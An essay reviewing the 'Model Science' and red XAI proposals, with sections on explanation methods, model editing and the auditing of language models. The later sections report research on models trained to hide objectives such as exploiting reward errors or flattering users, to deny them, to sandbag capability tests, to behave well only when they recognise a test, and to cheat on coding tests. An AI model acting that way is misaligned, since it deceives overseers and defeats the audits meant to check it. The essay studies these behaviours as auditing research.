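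Breiman suggested averaging the models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) objects that averaging often improves ordinary accuracy, but the average can do worse than the best single model on stress tests, which check how models behave under changed conditions. It recommends re-examining how the analyst set up the problem. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the effect to information lost in learning, which leaves room for several interpretations. Comparing models can reveal that the data are ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity may take new data, such as results from an experiment that varies x₁ and x₃ separately.

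### Discoveries in chemistry and chess

Biecek and Samek hope that scientists will use explanations to form hypotheses as well as to check models. One of their examples is the discovery of a class of antibiotics by Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023. The researchers tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score 12,076,365 compounds.

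For the compounds that looked effective and safe, a search algorithm removed atoms and bonds to find a small piece that the model still scored highly. The researchers called this piece a rationale. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible structural class. The researchers tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *S. aureus*, and reduced infections in mice.

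A model can help find an antibiotic without any explanation, as a black-box model did with halicin. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) contrasts that discovery with Wong and colleagues' later study, in which the explanation grouped a long list of separate candidates into families that chemists could test and extend. The explanation identified which part of a molecule the model associated with activity, but only further experiments could establish how that part harms bacteria.

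Biecek and Samek's other example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network represents many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. This work closely fits Biecek and Samek's agenda, but the agenda did not prompt it, because an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), predates their paper.

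AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, along the continuation it preferred and along some it rejected. For each concept they looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. Among all such vectors they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero entries. The vector then stands for something that is more present in the continuation AlphaZero preferred.

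To find which of these vectors could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that matched a vector and checked whether it improved on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

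Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

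In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king. AlphaZero then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen and soon gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. The explanation method chose and grouped the examples, and the players had to work out what the examples had in common. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, the chosen examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters, who may have improved partly because they had learned to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility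 and call the result a proof of concept.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of a similar gap in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

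### Model Science in 2025

The AlphaZero studies examine one trained model in depth, which is what Biecek and Samek want from Model Science. They contrast this with data science, in which an analyst typically fits many models to one dataset. In Model Science, the researcher keeps the model fixed and varies the data, including artificial data made to probe the model.

Biecek and Samek divide the discipline into four pillars. Verification asks whether a model works, explanation asks how it works, control changes its behaviour, and interface concerns how people interact with it. For verification they propose a scale of evaluation levels. They call it a five-level scale, but it has six entries, because it starts at zero:

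| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| 0 | No test, or use for a new task without checking |
| 1 | The data that trained the model |
| 2 | Separate data of the same kind, such as a random sample held back from training |
| 3 | Data from a different time, place or device |
| 4 | A deliberate search for failures, without access to the model's internal structure |
| 5 | A deliberate search for failures, with full access to the model |

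An insurer's pricing model might pass level 2 on a random sample of past customers but fail level 3 on next year's customers. At level 4, a tester enters different mileages, as a customer might, to see which gives the lowest price. At level 5, the tester has the model itself and can calculate which change would lower the price most. Anyone can do this if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

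The scale shows how little a good score on held-back data proves. Its levels are not strictly ordered, however, because a model that resists manipulation may still fail on next year's customers. The scale also does not require anyone to understand the model. A husky classifier that relies on snow would fail at level 3 if the tester chose photographs without snow, and an explanation helps by suggesting that choice.

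Red and blue remain as two perspectives within the explanation pillar. Most of the work Biecek and Samek describe under that pillar is red, and they write that XAI is moving from justifying predictions to questioning models.

In the interface pillar, Biecek and Samek return to much of what they had played down in 2024. They now call users' trust and understanding "central metrics" for tools that let people explore a model, and they recommend user studies of how people respond to explanations. The reversal is only partial, because they want trust to match a model's reliability, and in 2024 they had objected to user studies mainly as a requirement for developers' tools. But many of the interfaces they describe in 2025 are for developers and analysts. They also cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and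 became overconfident in their models.

### The 2026 version

*The Case for Model Science*, which has six authors, changes the list of four to verify, explore, steer and refine. Verify keeps its earlier meaning, and explore replaces explanation. Steer means changing a trained model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by removing dangerous knowledge. Refine studies how training and adaptation affect behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a language model that researchers had trained further to write insecure code also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

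The list no longer includes "interface", so users have no separate category. Red and blue appear under "explore" as two purposes an explanation may serve. Audits for fairness and bias come under "verify", so auditors need not be classed as red or blue. Many of the examples now come from mechanistic interpretability, which was largely missing in 2024.

Biecek and Samek have also become more critical of explanation methods. The 2026 paper presents Rudin's objections to post hoc explanations, which Biecek and Samek had earlier applied only to blue XAI, as open problems for exploration in general. It adds that judging an explanation requires knowing what the model relies on, which researchers usually do not know. This position is closer to Haufe and colleagues' demand for a standard of correctness than to the earlier view of explanation as an interactive process.

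The paper's main practical request is for shared catalogues. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than a million of them but mostly treats them as separate items. A better catalogue would record which models were derived from which, so that when someone finds a bias in one, users of the models derived from it could be warned. A second catalogue would collect findings, with each entry describing one behaviour of one version of a model and linking to the evidence. The paper suggests that a non-profit consortium should run this second catalogue, check contributions and delay publishing flaws that could cause harm. Neuronpedia, an open website where researchers share features they have found inside models, already does part of this. A catalogue might also prevent mistakes like the one in *Model Science*, which credits the AlphaZero teaching study to two researchers who did not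 carry it out.

Biecek and his five co-authors want researchers to study important models individually, even after newer ones have overtaken them. They compare this to neuroscience, where studying one patient, known as H.M., helped reveal the role of the hippocampus in memory. Their example from AI is the discovery of induction heads in GPT-2, an early language model. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. They argue that this finding still helps researchers understand later models, while the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered in 2019 no longer matter.

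The Rashomon quartet shows a weakness in this comparison. Human brains share most of their structure, but two models with the same accuracy may work in different ways, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Biecek and Samek accept that single cases only generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test on groups. A catalogue of findings would help with this testing.

The authors most expect the objection that all the parts of Model Science already exist. Verification, interpretability and auditing have their own conferences, and other researchers proposed studying AI systems as scientific subjects years earlier. The authors largely agree and claim only to bring these ideas together. But in their experience, people who study vision models often do not know who is doing the closest work on language models, and auditors rarely come across research that might explain the failures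 they find. They offer no data on this, though the XAI and mechanistic interpretability communities do work largely separately, which fits their account.

A second objection is that the separate fields may reflect healthy specialisation, and that merging them too early would dilute their expertise. The authors answer that they want common vocabulary, standards and meetings, not a merger. They cite the Society for Neuroscience, which gave anatomists, physiologists and psychologists a place to meet without abolishing their fields. This makes the proposal easier to accept but less ambitious. Conferences could add a category for studies of single models, as the paper asks, even if nobody agreed on the four headings, which the authors changed within a year.

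## The argument that questioning models makes AI safer

Biecek and Samek say that safe AI depends on red XAI, but they give their reasons in a single paragraph about frontier models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody considered during training, so nobody has tested the models on them.
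2. Ordinary evaluation, such as measuring accuracy on held-back data, misses some of the flaws that matter for those tasks.
3. Explanations reveal such flaws.
4. Developers who understand a flaw can fix it, or at least control the model.

The first two claims are the easiest to support. *The Case for Model Science* cites an audit in which OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1 per cent of transcripts. Some 38 per cent of the inventions were harmful, for example because they contained violent language. Biecek and Samek had noted that the problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because Whisper filled their long pauses with made-up statements. A good benchmark score would not have warned a hospital about this. But the auditors found the problem by comparing transcripts with recordings, without having to explain how Whisper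 works. The case for red XAI therefore depends on whether explanations help people find or fix anything that more thorough testing would not.

### Flaws that explanations revealed

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gives right answers by relying on an irrelevant cue, as the husky classifier did with snow.

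The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier. Both recognised horses accurately in the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection. To find out how, the researchers, who included Samek, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The scores R₁ to R_d that reach the d pixels add up to the output: R₁ + … + R_d = f(x).

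The neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's fell on the lower left corner of the picture, where a small copyright tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern among the collection's 9,963 images. Ordinary testing could not expose the problem, because the tags helped the classifier on the test images too. To check the explanation, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

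Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the heatmaps automatically, a method Biecek and Samek later recommended for finding unexpected flaws. The older classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Grouping also exposed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps by hand. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, usually plain blue, that made the pictures square.

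A flaw in a general-purpose model can do more damage, because many other models may inherit it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a general model of medical images, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, the preprint of the 2025 study on models trained without labelled examples. They used chest X-rays from a large, older collection without COVID-19 and a small, mixed collection that included it. The detector was right in 88.6 per cent of cases, giving equal weight to the groups with and without COVID-19, and it made no mistakes on the large collection. But it wrongly flagged ten of the 25 test images without COVID-19 in the small collection.

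An extension of LRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented certain COVID-19 scans as similar because they had similar text printed on them. Breaking down the accuracy by source would also have exposed the false alarms, but only to someone who knew the sources and thought to check. The explanation pointed to the cause and didn't require knowing the sources.

Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired two other models. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, relied partly on logos to recognise trucks. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Removing the internal features that responded most to text brought accuracy on pictures with logos back to 85.0 per cent. The other model detected defects in factory products and relied partly on fine-grained noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths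 out such noise, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring every image before analysis restored its overall performance.

These repairs are good evidence that an explanation can lead to a safer model. But researchers tend to publish the flaws they find, so such cases cannot show how many flaws explanations miss.

### Flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can test explanations by planting flaws and checking which ones the explanations reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and forest with 97 per cent accuracy. Feature attribution methods correctly highlighted the backgrounds. The methods were much less useful when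 the researchers gave a tenth of the training pictures the wrong label, because the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one for the same picture with the right label.

The researchers also asked 54 people whether they would recommend dog classifiers for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject that classifier. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

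Unlike the researchers in those experiments, a developer may not know where to look, a situation Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Attribution methods usually highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were in the image, but did poorly with the blur. The methods also tended to highlight the tag in sound models that did not rely on it, which would lead a developer to try to fix a flaw that did not exist.

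A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heatmaps of faulty and sound models on ordinary pictures, and concluded that the methods would not reveal the problem. Their figures are less clear, because in the tag experiments the faulty models' heatmaps did look different for three of the four attribution methods. For these three, the similarity between the two sets of heatmaps was between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly the range the researchers describe as weak. This difference would rarely help a developer, who usually has no sound model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

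The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. Without a warning about possible irrelevant cues, no group conclusively rejected the faulty model, whichever explanations it saw. With a warning, only the group using TCAV did. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has named. The explanations did have some effect on people who had no warning, enough to raise a doubt about the faulty model but probably not enough to stop its release. Those who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3.

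Rare flaws are even harder to find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes removing all negative reviews containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as praise, but fewer than 3.3 per cent of the sentences contained the word. A developer who reads explanations for 20 random sentences therefore has at most a 49 per cent chance of seeing one that shows the flaw. Idahl and colleagues suggest grouping explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. The copyright tag was easier to find because it was visible, always looked the same and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures.

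### Whether understanding helps with repairs

Biecek and Samek write that developers need to understand a model to control it. As an example, they cite Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located facts inside GPT models and changed them. They suggest that developers could use such knowledge to make a model forget something.

Meng's method for locating a fact, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. The researcher runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original internal activity at one place in the network. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that place contains information about the fact. Meng's editing method, ROME, changes the weights in a layer where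 such recoveries are large on average.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a language model shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood at various layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An increase from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 99 per cent.

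ROME averaged 99 per cent at its usual layer and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Edits at the layers researchers usually choose worked even though many facts seemed to be stored elsewhere.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) as the place where it represents truth. Simple changes to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of change to random heads did little. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible change at each location, random heads often worked equally well. They also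 tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, changing that head alone was enough. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour resides where the edit was made. A developer also couldn't rely on watching the 16 heads for signs of dishonesty, because changes elsewhere could make the model dishonest.

These results weaken the claim that control requires understanding. Biecek and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that researchers can often steer a model without knowing why the method works. They also point out that doctors used aspirin for more than seven decades before anyone discovered how it works.

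Understanding may still matter for predicting an edit's side effects. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research in which edits that succeeded on the original prompt worked less well when people asked natural questions or when researchers made many edits in sequence. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most of this research concerns simple facts because they are the easiest to edit and check. A developer could not remove a tendency to deceive users by replacing a single sentence. The repair of CLIP better supports Biecek and Samek's case, because there the explanation identified what to remove and the model improved.

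### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

A language model could have a harmful tendency that it does not admit when asked. In the 2025 study "Auditing language models for hidden objectives", Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find one. A red team trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and four blue teams tried to discover this objective. These colours reverse Biecek and Samek's, since here the blue teams question the model.

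The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the successful teams combined several techniques, so the result does not show how much explanations of the model's internal activity contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the techniques separately in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the behaviour.

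The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary chat. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them used data from inside the model. One supplied the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, another had it write the user's next message, and the most successful gave it plain text to complete outside the chat format. For each tool, a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools gave no advantage over chat.

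Tools that used the model's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent where the hidden behaviour came from documents describing it and the training against confession was weaker. They made the agent slightly worse where the training against confession was stronger.

Internal tools helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed internal features related to AI governance. But supplying the first words of the model's answers worked in 15. In another case, the sparse autoencoder displayed features for programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles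 and code. Like the people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, it had relevant evidence but didn't understand it.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to flaws that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 61 small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. Models trained in different ways to have the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily tools that examine a model's internals exposed it depended heavily on the training. The tools often did worse when the researchers had built the quirk into a normal training stage, which they consider more realistic, than when they had added it afterwards. Earlier successes at finding planted behaviours may therefore have come from tests that were too easy.

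Some of the failures may also be misleading. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to hide. The screened models seem to be smaller versions than those in the main AuditBench results, but an auditor cannot fairly be blamed for missing a behaviour that hardly occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that current mechanistic tools still give auditing agents no clear gains.

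### Whether testing is enough

If testing finds more hidden behaviours than internal tools do, developers might be able to make AI safe without understanding it. Biecek and colleagues (2026) expect some readers to object that monitoring and attacks by testers can together provide enough evidence that a model behaves acceptably. They have two replies.

Biecek and Samek first argue that testers cover only the situations they anticipate, while the worst failures may come in new ones. This is true, but many explanation methods have the same limitation. A heatmap explains a model's answer for one picture, so if no picture contains the hospital tag, no heatmap can highlight it. Methods that examine a model's internal features without starting from a particular input might avoid this problem, but a person must still recognise which of the many features matter.

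Their stronger reply is that a model may pass a test because it is safe, or because it has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, and its answers may look the same in both cases. Researchers have built models of this kind for study. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. They also cite work by Tim Hua and colleagues, who changed the internal activity of a model that could recognise tests so that it acted as if it were in normal use. In Hua's experiment, internal access improved the test, which is a more modest use than explaining the whole model.

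This reply shows why developers would benefit from understanding a model's internal workings, but not that they can yet understand them reliably. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that nobody knows whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find natural ones. A developer who certified a model as safe using tools that inspect its internals would not know how often those tools fail.

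### Whether companies keep their methods secret

Biecek and Samek suggest that companies may keep red methods private to protect the security of their models, as well as to guard a "secret sauce" from competitors. Companies have nevertheless published a good deal. Researchers at Anthropic co-wrote *AuditBench*, which came with its models, auditing agent and evaluation code. Anthropic also released Petri, a program that tests models through long conversations. Google researchers co-wrote both studies by Adebayo and colleagues and the one by Hase and colleagues.

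None of this rules out better private methods, and publications alone never could. Companies may also be more willing to publish methods than findings. Publishing a way to search for flaws does a company little harm if competitors already have something similar, but publishing the flaws in its own product can help attackers and embarrass the company. Biecek and colleagues list internal documents among the places where findings about individual models are now kept, out of reach of others working on related models.
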